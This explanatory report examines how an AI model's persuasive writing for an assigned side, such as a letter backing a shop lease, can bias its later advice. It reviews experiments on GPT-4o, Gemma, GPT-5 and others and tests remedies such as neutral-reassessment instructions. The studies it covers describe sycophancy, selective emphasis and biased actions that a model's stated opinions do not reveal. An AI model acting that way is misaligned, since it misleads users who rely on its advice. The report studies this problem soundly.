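# Resetting context and role to separate an AI's advocacy from its advice

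## The problem and how to measure it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. People ask these assistants both to argue for a side and to give advice. In this report, advocacy is text a model writes for a side the user assigned. Advice is the model's answer when the user asks what it recommends or believes on balance. When a user asks for advocacy and then advice in the same conversation, the argument the model wrote can bias its advice.

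A shop owner has a draft five-year lease and a doubtful business partner. The owner pastes the lease into a chat, adds that similar units on the street rent for about 15% more, and asks for a letter to convince the partner that the lease is a good deal. The model writes a good letter that emphasizes the rent and the corner position and only briefly mentions a clause that makes the tenant pay for structural repairs. Then the owner asks, "should I sign it?"

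The owner now needs an answer that takes the full cost of the repairs clause into account. If the owner had instead asked for a letter against the lease, as a bargaining move with the landlord, and then asked the same question, the advice should be the same, but it may not be.

### What developers expect of the two replies

On paper, the companies that build these models treat the letter and the answer as different kinds of statement. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, separates sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's views. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request, though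 it may add a caveat that the essay does not reflect its considered view.

"Should I sign it?" calls for a sincere assertion. When Claude answers, Anthropic wants it to assert only what it believes, with neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to avoid creating false impressions, even through selective emphasis. A good advocacy letter consists mostly of selective emphasis. Anthropic also counts a deliberately noncommittal answer, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

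OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, makes a similar division. The model should give balanced answers by default, but should generally fulfil requests to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In one worked example, a user wants an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys. The approved reply makes the case, and a refusal counts as a violation. When nobody has asked for a one-sided case, the model must not use selective emphasis or omission to steer users toward an agenda of its own. Under a separate rule against sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement for their own sake, the facts in a reply to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes on teenage users, unsupported premises and model capabilities,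 along with minor edits, but mention none to the rule on requested arguments.

The lease also falls under OpenAI's rule on regulated advice, which says the model should give users information on legal, medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and the model declines to recommend for or against it but offers to set out a bull case and a bear case. The shop owner may likewise get only a list of considerations instead of a yes or no. Any bias would then be in the order of the considerations and the space given to each, where it is harder to see.

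None of these rules guarantees unbiased advice. If the letter has shifted the model's assessment, its report is still sincere in Anthropic's sense but poorly calibrated.

### Why the letter can reach the advice

A chat model keeps nothing between replies and works only from the text it is sent each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless"; a developer builds a conversation by including the earlier messages in the new request. Anthropic likewise tells developers that they send the full conversation history each time by default. So when the owner asks "should I sign it?", the chat application sends the model the lease, the request for a letter, the letter and the new question together.

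The letter does not have to be the model's own work. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, an older page of documentation, notes that earlier turns do not have to come from Claude and that developers can supply synthetic ones. Experimenters can therefore replace the model's letter with one by a person or another model and see whether the advice changes.

The context is all the text a model reads when it produces a reply, including its own earlier replies. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, the business running the application. AI companies train their models to rank these instructions above the user's messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this ranking through authority levels, with the higher level prevailing when instructions conflict. OpenAI has separate system and developer levels, both of which outrank the user, and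 "system prompt" here covers both.

An instance is a call to the model and the context it reads. Two instances of one model share their training, but neither has access to the other's conversation unless someone copies it. A fresh context is one that contains none of the earlier conversation. A separate instance is a second call, to the same or another model, with its own context. That context may include a handoff brief, which contains the facts and question that someone passes on from the advocacy conversation. Opening a new chat window does not always produce a fresh context, since some products store notes about the user and insert them into later chats.

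### Stance carryover and residual carryover

To measure the tilt, an experimenter needs a number for the advice. Let the owner ask for a score from 1 (certainly do not sign) to 7 (certainly sign). The experimenter runs the conversation many times with a letter in favour and many times with a letter against, then averages the scores in each group. A single pair of runs would not do, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and may give the same lease a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Stance carryover is the gap between the two averages:

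C = A(pro) − A(con)

A(pro) is the average advice score after the model has argued for the lease, and A(con) the average after it has argued against. If the scores are 5.2 and 3.4, C is 1.8 points. Residual carryover is the share of that gap left after someone applies a remedy:

R = C(with remedy) / C(without remedy)

All the scores below are invented, including those for the three unnamed remedies.

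| Condition | A(pro) | A(con) | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Remedy X | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Remedy Y | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Remedy Z | 4.3 | 4.7 | −0.4 | −0.22 |

Remedy X removes half the tilt and remedy Y removes all of it. Remedy Z overshoots and makes the model lean slightly against whatever it argued. An experimenter who tested only letters in favour would see the score fall from 5.2 to 4.3 under remedy Z and might report it as the best of the three.

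Because R is a ratio, random variation in the averages can change it greatly when the original carryover is small. If the original C is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the remedied gap changes R by 0.5. Advice can also be bad when C is zero, as when a model rates a ruinous lease 6 out of 7 after either letter.

One design compares two opposed letters, as psychologists did with essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another compares the advice before and after a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift in this second way, as the difference between a model's answer to a question with no accumulated context and its answer after context has accumulated. In the paper's debate task, two models each took a side on a moral dilemma or a safety question and tried to convince each other. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7%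 of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its first position, and the other three averaged between 13.4 and 19.1.

Those are large movements, but they come from a related task. Each model in the debate read its opponent's arguments as well as its own, and the 0-to-100 measure counts any move away from the first answer as positive, whichever side the model had defended, so the figures cannot be converted into C. A before-and-after percentage can also include answers that would have flipped if the question were simply repeated, whereas random flips tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from another.

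The answer the model gives without writing either letter is still worth collecting. If the model gives the lease 4.6 when it has the same facts and has argued neither side, then the letter in favour raised the score by 0.6 and the letter against lowered it by 1.2. C alone does not show this difference, which matters to an owner who wants to know how far to discount the advice after one particular letter.

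### Facts that ought to move the advice

Some changes in the advice are justified. The owner mentioned, while asking for the letter, that similar units cost about 15% more, and any competent adviser would take that into account. Suppose (these scores are invented too) that the model gives the lease 4.0 from the document alone, 4.6 once it also has the rent comparison, and 5.2 after writing the letter. The score rises by 1.2 from first to last, but the rent figure justifies half of that rise. Another result from Geng and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading long political texts, and the percentage does not separate sound learning from the effect of mere exposure.

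The for-and-against design handles this if both conversations start from the same lease and rent figure. The only planned difference is then the side the user assigned, which the experimenter could have chosen by coin toss. Because the assignment carries no information about the lease, advice is unjustified to the extent that it depends on the assignment.

The overall difference between the two groups is a bias, even though individual points in the letters can deserve weight. Writing the letter in favour may reveal a real advantage that the model would otherwise have missed, and writing the letter against may reveal a real drawback. Each discovery is a good reason for the model to change its advice, so part of C might reflect honest learning. But the model found the advantage because it was looking only for advantages, and an adviser who knows they have done only half the search should either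 do the other half or discount the result.

Letters also contain claims that nobody supplied. The model might add a line about rising footfall on the street because letters of this kind tend to include one. That line is still in the context when the owner asks for advice, and it looks much like the rent figure. Any change it causes in the advice is carryover, however factual the line sounds.

A useful remedy removes the effect of the assigned side and keeps the facts. Deleting the whole conversation and asking again with only the lease attached would bring both groups to 4.0, with both C and R at zero. But the advice would be worse than it could have been, because the rent comparison would be deleted along with the letter.

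### Four routes into the advice

The most direct route is the text of the argument. A neutral-reassessment instruction tells the model to set its earlier argument aside and judge afresh. A role switch declares a change in the model's job, such as from advocate to adviser, usually in the system prompt. Both leave the letter in the context and add a line about how to treat it. Clearing the conversation removes the letter, and trimming removes it if the cut includes it. A separate instance never receives the letter unless the handoff brief quotes it.

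The user's own wording can also convey the stance. An owner who writes "help me show my partner what a great deal this is" appears to have an opinion, and a sycophantic model will agree with it. Trimming that deletes only the model's replies leaves this request in place. A fresh context doesn't help either if the last message reads "so I should sign, right?" or if the owner writes a handoff brief with the same slant. An instruction to reassess can address this if it covers the user's framing as well as the letter. In most experiments the wording of the request changes along with the side, so C includes the effects of both the wording and the letter. With synthetic turns, an experimenter can hold the request fixed and swap only the letter.

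The third route is a summary or a stored memory. Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary that the model then works from. This can help by removing the letter's rhetoric, but a summary that reads "the user has established that the lease is favourable" keeps the conclusion without the reasoning needed to check it. Clearing a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and a separate instance running under the same account may receive that memory. Closing this route requires a neutral summary or a call without stored memories.

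A model's default lean is the side it favours on a question with no earlier conversation, and it comes from training. For instance, a model might be wary of long leases in general. Deleting text doesn't change this lean. An instruction or a role switch could shift it, though neither is meant to, and a different model may have the same lean or a different one. Because the lean is present after both letters, it largely cancels out of C. If an owner removes every trace of the letter, R is zero even though the advice still reflects the full default lean.

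## What carries the stance forward

A remedy works only if it removes whatever is biasing the advice, and the lease example has more than one possible cause. The text of the letter, which is still in the context, may be enough to bias the advice, whoever wrote it. Authorship may matter if models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said before. Or the role may be the cause, since the owner asked the model to act as an advocate and it may still be acting as one when the owner asks for advice.

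Each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If the text is the cause, someone has to take the letter out of the context. If authorship is the cause, relabelling the letter as another person's work might be enough. If the role is the cause, a clear change of role could correct the advice even if the letter stays in the context. The experiments suggest that these causes combine.

### Essays for and against Putin

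*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of advocacy followed by advice. The team used induced compliance, a method from social psychology in which an experimenter gets people to argue for a view they do not hold and then asks what they think. In such studies, people have often moved toward the position they argued. The team tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o in October 2024, through the ordinary ChatGPT website with memory turned off.

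Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations. In 50, the researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words on whether Vladimir Putin is a good or a bad leader. They said it could freely choose the side, but added that they already had some anti-Putin essays and needed more in favour. In another 50, they said they needed more against him. In the last 50, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution, which gives an estimate of the model's default lean.

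The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic policy and vision. They put each question in its own branch of the conversation so one rating could not influence another. They had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings drifted between days and between accounts, so they ran the three kinds of conversation in matched sets, each on a single day and account.

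Before the ratings, every conversation included the sentence "Please do not base your answers on the prior task" and a request for the model's true perceptions. This amounts to an instruction to reassess neutrally, but the ratings still followed the essay's stance. Putin's combined score (average 0, standard deviation 1) was 1.035 after the favourable essays, −0.002 after the essays on statistics and −1.033 after the hostile ones.

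Lehr and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

d = (1.035 + 1.033) / 0.547 ≈ 3.78

Their own figure for d, from unrounded data, is 3.775. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, and here the two sets of ratings barely overlap. But d is high partly because GPT-4o gives much the same rating each time, which makes the spread small, and d does not show how many points the advice moved.

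In the first pilot, the team simply told GPT-4o to write an essay for one side. It rated Putin's overall leadership 5.24 after arguing for him, 3.98 after the unrelated essay and 2.88 after arguing against him. Stance carryover, the gap between the for and against ratings, was therefore 2.36 points on a 7-point scale, roughly the distance from "slightly good" to "slightly bad". The gap varied widely by question, from 3.14 points for Putin's leadership style to only 0.56 for whether he is visionary or short-sighted. GPT-4o called him visionary after either essay, so asking only about vision would have made the carryover look modest.

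The prompts in these three pilots requested answers based on broad knowledge but did not tell the model to disregard the essay. The pilots' prompts, questions and scoring differ too much from those of the main studies for a comparison to show how much that instruction helped. The main studies show that a strong tilt persists despite the instruction, but they had no matched group that did not receive it, so they do not provide a value for residual carryover.

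### Ordered and "freely chosen" essays

Lehr and colleagues saw that the result of Study 1 may simply reflect praise in the context making more praise likely. They reasoned that, if so, the text should have the same effect however the user had asked for it. So in Study 2, with 900 conversations, they kept the free-choice wording in half and used an order in the other half, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

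| Request | Score after essay for | Score after unrelated essay | Score after essay against | Gap between for and against | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.846 | −0.100 | −0.913 | 1.759 | 3.229 |
| "Freely choose" | 1.241 | 0.005 | −1.081 | 2.322 | 4.179 |

The gap was about a third larger when the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them, to check whether the "chosen" essays were just better. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, but add that this does not imply consciousness.

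The row for ordered essays matters more to someone who wants good advice, because people who want a letter usually ask for one without offering a choice. Even when GPT-4o has no choice, the gap is about three quarters the size of the larger one. The choice effect is also less stable, since a few of the team's 12 pilots did not clearly show it. It is in doubt in people too, because a replication across 39 laboratories failed to support it.

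Two of the pilots hint that getting the model to state that it wrote to order may weaken the tilt. In one, with 20 conversations per condition, the gap in ratings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping after ordered essays was 2.18 points. In the next, the researchers first asked GPT-4o to acknowledge that it had had no choice about the essay, and the gap was 1.03. With the free-choice wording and a matching question about having chosen, the gap fell much less, from 2.35 to 1.95. The samples are small, the researchers had also edited the rating question slightly, and they did not assign conversations to the two pilots at random. Still, if the acknowledgment does weaken the tilt, that would be hard to explain if only the essay's text mattered.

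### When the user supplies the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected to the talk of selfhood. They argued that everything a model writes depends on its context, so a "context window effect" cannot be an alternative to another explanation. They added that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically. A difference between "freely choose" and "I insist" might be another example.

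The researchers then tested whether it mattered who supplied the essay by rerunning Study 1 in three versions. In each, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The first version used the chat website, and the second used the API, the interface through which developers send requests to a model. The third put the whole exchange into a single message, with tags marking the essay as the model's or the user's. In all three, ratings of Putin moved toward the side the essay took, whoever had supplied it.

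This is good evidence that an argument can shift GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o didn't write it. It is weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference, because the published text gives no effect sizes for the two conditions. The reruns also repeated only Study 1, where every request for a Putin essay offered a choice, so they don't test the comparison in Study 2. And an essay in the user's message can look like the user's own opinion, so GPT-4o might follow its own essay and the user's for different reasons and still give the same ratings.

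The original team responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). They reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the critics' evidence. The two groups therefore still disagree about whether authorship matters.

The shop owner can act without waiting for them to settle it. Opening a new chat for a fresh opinion helps only if the letter stays out of it. Pasting in the letter for reference and asking whether to sign would nearly recreate the user-supplied condition of Cummins and colleagues, and on GPT-4o it would bring the tilt back. A one-sided handoff brief carries the same risk, although *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that most of the models' negative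 or neutral opinions did not change after one-sided arguments.

### What the label on the text adds

Authorship had a clear effect in a related task with much less text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer. The researchers sometimes left Gemma's first answer visible in the context and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

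Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the supposed adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden, but rose well above what its accuracy justified when the answer was visible, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

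Then the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer had come from a different model, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The answer was still in the context, so its presence alone cannot explain the original result. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers planted a wrong answer as Gemma's own, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not blindly copying either.

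The two experiments put different things in the context, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Cummins and colleagues. "My answer is b" contains no argument. It conveys only that someone judged b to be correct, so it matters a great deal who that was. A 600-word essay contains reasons, which can influence a reader regardless of who wrote them. If that is right, telling a model that someone else wrote the lease letter would remove one source of bias, but the letter's arguments could still influence the model's advice. No experiment has tested this by requesting a letter and then asking for advice.

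Moving text between speakers can also change how much it counts. Chat models receive their context with tags that mark each part as the user's or the assistant's, the assistant being the model. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, measured what 52 models do when the two disagree. In their test conversations, the user and the assistant give different values for the same symbol or different colours for the same object, and the researchers then ask the model which is right. Neither side has any evidence, and the researchers balanced who spoke last. They score each model as

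bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where N_user is the number of answers that match the user's claim and N_assistant the number that match the assistant's. A score of 1 means the model always follows the user, and −1 means it always follows the text tagged as its own.

GPT-4o had the highest user bias, close to 0.8, meaning about nine in ten of the answers counted went the user's way. GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models showed little or no bias, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were generally close to neutral. User bias rose when Pan and colleagues trained smaller models on data about which replies people prefer, and fell when they trained them on worked reasoning. They could also train a model to lean either way on the symbols and colours, and the lean carried over to debates about philosophy and policy.

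So GPT-4o may have been an unusually favourable model for showing that a user's essay shifts the ratings. The same finding makes pasting riskier on that model. The lease letter has the assistant's tag in the original chat but the user's tag when it is pasted into a new one, and GPT-4o may give it more weight there. The change of tag should matter less on a model with a score near zero. The test used assertions with no supporting argument, so we can't use it to predict how much weight a full letter would gain.

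### Models after GPT-4o

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with several later models, and there appears to be no published rerun of the essay experiment on a model from 2026. A related result suggests improvement. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compares how GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate a suspect's guilt after reading evidence about a crime. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, although the order should not matter, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. This task tests sensitivity to how a context is arranged and does not involve the model advocating a position.

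Other evidence is less reassuring. Geng and colleagues, whose debates shifted GPT-5 more than any other model they tested, ran the same before-and-after comparison on three other tasks. In one, a model spent up to ten rounds trying to talk another model out of its initial view. In another, a model read political texts, and in the last, it researched political topics itself. The table shows the debate results beside the percentage of stated positions that changed in these tasks. The persuasion column covers the version in which the persuader relied on information.

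| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The debate and persuasion sessions covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, whereas the reading and research sessions covered 51 political survey questions, so the debate column can be compared only with the persuasion column, and reading only with research. If arguing an assigned side were what changes a model's stance, debate should produce more change than persuasion, but it did so only for DeepSeek. This fits the view that a model can be affected by an argument it did not produce. The test is weak, though, because a debater's own arguments may offset some of the effect of its opponent's.

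The gap between reading and research is more relevant to the lease. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its positions after reading texts that the researchers had picked, but only 1.7% after finding its own material. This may be because a model doing its own research comes across more than one side, as an adviser should and someone writing a sales letter does not.

Geng and colleagues also measured actions. They gave the models tools for completing tasks, where the choice of tool could imply support for or opposition to a policy, and recorded which ones the models used. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its actions but only about a quarter of its stated positions. In the persuasion sessions, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. So if an owner asks the model for an opinion on the lease and then asks it to negotiate, it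 could negotiate with a bias that its opinion does not reveal.

### Whether the model is still playing the advocate

The remaining suspect is the role. Here researchers have looked inside models, at the patterns of numbers, called representations, that a model computes as it reads. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a simple classifier on the representations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then followed its output through a conversation with a margin score:

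margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For each question q, φ is the classifier's score for an answer, a⁺ is the true answer, and a⁻ is the false one. The total is positive if the model's representations still separate true from false in the usual direction, and negative if they have flipped. The researchers also trained the classifier on conversations in which a user had declared "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that it wouldn't just track what the model was about to say.

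Gemma was given two ready-made conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it goes from explaining chakras to calling itself a god. In both, Gemma's representations for general science questions held up, but those for questions about the conversation's topic flipped. Its answers changed correspondingly. Accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A user who checked the model with a few unrelated questions would have found nothing wrong.

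Gemma had not written either conversation, and a live version of the consciousness conversation had a similar effect. Authorship therefore seems not to matter here, although the replayed text did carry the assistant's tag. Two further experiments suggest that the role Gemma is playing matters. When Gemma read a script in which two AIs argue for and against their own consciousness, its representations shifted back and forth with the side it was playing. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant replied with one, the representations changed far less, even though the text was again in the assistant's turn. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play and caution against treating them as changes of belief.

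If a model's representations shift when its role changes, they might shift back when it becomes an adviser. However, the experiment had Gemma switch between opposing advocates and never asked it to become a neutral judge.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much shallower effects. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and used a similar classifier on statements the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false. A system prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time, but its representation of what is true changed little. Even after the researchers trained the model on 300 examples of a character's speech, those falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from the level of false statements to that of true ones. When the researchers wrote such a claim into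 the trained model's reply and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the claim 14.2% of the time.

The role did leave some trace. When a system prompt set the role, the classifier rated falsehoods the character would have believed as less false than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters. More intensive character training had a stronger effect, and the model then defended the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time. But such training changes the model itself, which an owner does not do by asking for a letter.

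The most likely reason for the difference between the two papers is what the context contained. In the conversations that flipped Gemma's representations, the assistant had made claims about the topic of the test questions for several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who it was and then tested claims that nobody had argued for. Writing a persuasive letter resembles the Gemma conversations because the model argues about the exact question on which the owner wants advice. But it is also an open performance on request, like the science-fiction story that barely affected Gemma.

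The Putin essays were open performances too, and they moved the ratings by a wide margin. One explanation is that the classifiers test plain facts, while rating a leader requires the model to weigh many facts against each other. A model could get every fact right and still weigh them differently after writing an essay. If asked about the lease, it would correctly report that the tenant pays for structural repairs, but it would give that clause more or less weight as a reason not to sign, depending on which letter it had just written.

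## Telling the model to reassess neutrally

The cheapest remedy, the neutral-reassessment instruction, costs the shop owner one extra sentence before the question about signing.

People word this instruction in several ways. "Ignore what you wrote" identifies the text to disregard. With "Be objective", the model has to work out what would violate that standard. "Answer as if you had never seen the letter" calls for a hypothetical judgment. In all three cases, the model has to discount text that is still in its context. "Consider the opposite" works differently, because the model adds new arguments to the context before it answers.

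### Judging as if the letter were not there

To follow "ignore the letter" exactly, the model would have to give the answer it would have given without the letter. It can only estimate that answer, because it computes every answer from the whole context. It could correct for the letter, for example by lowering its rating of the lease after writing in favour of it, but it has to know how far the letter moved that rating. Correcting too little leaves some of the bias, while correcting too much biases the advice against whatever the letter argued.

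People also have trouble setting aside what they know. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the problem to hindsight bias, in which people misjudge what they would have thought before they learned a fact. Telling people to overcome the bias does not remove it, and neither does rewarding them for pretending not to know. With a language model, though, an experimenter can leave the fact out and record the model's output. Christian and Mazor used this to check how close each instruction brings a model to the answer it gives without the fact.

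Their first test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote nine versions of each, eight with different combinations of race and gender and one with neither. They gave these to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and measured in logits how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". Each extra logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and its score when it did not know the person's race or gender.

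| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Imagine you never saw the original, and use this redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the uninformed ones, and asking directly for the hypothetical judgment moved them furthest. Even when the models had a redacted copy in the conversation and were told to think only about that copy, their answers were further off than with no instruction.

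By another measure, most of the instructions helped. They reduced the differences between groups, and with the redacted copy neither race nor gender had a detectable systematic effect. Both results can be true because an instruction can also make a model more or less likely to say "yes" to everyone, which moves all the answers away from the uninformed ones even as the groups get closer together. An instruction could also change which group the model favoured in a single decision. On one scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but it favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

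The second test is closer to the lease case, because the model had to take a side. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as two flatmates arguing about washing up, and always gave both accounts in full. They labelled one account as the user's, then swapped the labels and measured how much the model's support for a position changed. This measure is similar to stance carryover. The change was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1.

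Telling GPT-4.1 to "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me" or "Answer as if you didn't know which party was me" reduced its gap to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, roughly 27% to 71% of the original. These figures are averages, and the model still favoured the user in some disputes and the opponent in others. When told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 overshot to −5.94 logits, siding against the user by well over half the original margin. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 logits whatever the instruction.

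This evidence is indirect, since neither model had argued for anything. Both also had to answer in one word, with no room to reason. Their answers came much closer to neutral when they could consult a copy of themselves that had never received the biasing details, but that is a different remedy from telling a model to reassess neutrally.

### Reminders to be objective or critical

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests newer models and longer texts. It studies passive exposure, meaning text that enters the context without any instruction to endorse it and that should not change the answer. The main experiment has 24 choices between a more and a less cautious action. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding 80 sets of greeting cards and can either try it on ten sets first or use it on all of them. Before the question, the model reads either a report on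 industrial procedures that failed after many repetitions or one on procedures that kept working. Neither report mentions the arts centre or its cards.

With no report, eight models chose the less cautious action 43.4% of the time on average. The report of failures lowered that rate by 24.6 percentage points, and the report of successes raised it by 25.3. The effects were largest in the commercial models, which answered without a reasoning step. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shifted about 40 points in either direction, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50.5% to 0.5% after it read about failures.

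The team's shopping tasks avoid the objection that a report of failed procedures is a weak but real reason for caution, because each task has one correct answer, the cheapest product that meets every listed requirement. Across five models, customer reviews of irrelevant things like packaging raised the average chance of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%. Criticising the wrong product raised its chances of being chosen almost as much as praising it (17.1 points against 19.2). Reading passages on other subjects also raised the models' acceptance of false claims about wind turbines from 13.7% to 28.2%. For example, one passage described a sawmill conveyor that constantly needed fresh gearbox fluid, and the false claim was that turbine gearboxes need an oil change every 500 hours.

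Some models are easier to sway than others. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unpleasant anecdotes before clear-cut moral choices. The small Llama 3.2 3B became over 30% less likely to choose the moral action, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct.

Zheng and colleagues then tried two reminders on five open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not on the commercial models. To test the first reminder, they used 15 choices between buying and renting a home, wind and nuclear power, or remote and office work. Before each choice, the model read a real Reddit comment in favour of one side or the other. The comments gave personal experiences and preferences but no facts about the case in hand. The researchers then added "Please remain objective when answering this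 question" to the end of the question.

The design resembles that of the two opposed lease letters, so the gap between the two comments can serve as a proxy for stance carryover, and the share of that gap that remains can serve as a proxy for residual carryover.

| Topic | Gap without reminder (points) | Gap with reminder (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55.5 | 46.5 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 39.9 | 32.1 | 0.80 |
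| Work | 27.8 | 23.7 | 0.85 |

The reminder therefore removed between 15% and 20% of the gap. At that rate, the invented 1.8-point carryover for the lease would still be about 1.5 points. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, comments in favour of buying had slightly more influence with the reminder than without it.

The researchers added a second reminder, "When using external information, evaluate it critically", to the choices about caution. In these five models, the effect of reading about failures shrank from −14.1 points to −8.9, or by about 37%. That reduction is uncertain, since its p-value after correction for the number of tests was 0.067, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect of reading about successes grew slightly, from 21.5 points to 22.9, so the gap between the two reports fell only from 35.6 points to 31.7.

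### A gap that shrinks because the baseline moved

Even the 37% figure looks better than it is. The next table shows how often the five models chose the less cautious action, with and without the critical reminder.

| What the models read first | Without reminder | With reminder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 42.7% | 34.2% | −8.5 |
| Report of failures | 28.6% | 25.4% | −3.2 |
| Report of successes | 64.2% | 57.1% | −7.1 |

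The effect of the report of failures is the second row minus the first. If the reminder had worked by helping the models disregard the report, the 28.6% should have risen towards 42.7%. It fell instead. The gap closed only because the reminder made the models much more cautious when they had read nothing at all. In unrounded figures:

change in effect = change after report − change without report = −3.23 − (−8.46) = +5.23 points

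Zheng and colleagues call this risk "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". These tasks cannot show whether the extra caution is good or bad, because neither action is the correct one.

The same thing could mislead someone testing an instruction on the lease. Suppose the model rates the lease 4.6 with no letter and 3.4 after a letter against it, and that adding "be critical" changes those scores to 3.9 and 3.2. The letter's apparent effect drops from 1.2 points to 0.7, but the owner who has the letter gets more negative advice, with a score of 3.2 instead of 3.4.

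Comparing opposed letters avoids this error, because a shift common to both scores cancels out. But it also hides the shift. An instruction that made the model give every lease a 4 would bring the gap between the scores to zero while making the advice useless. Someone testing an instruction should also try it with no letter, and on some leases where the right answer is clear.

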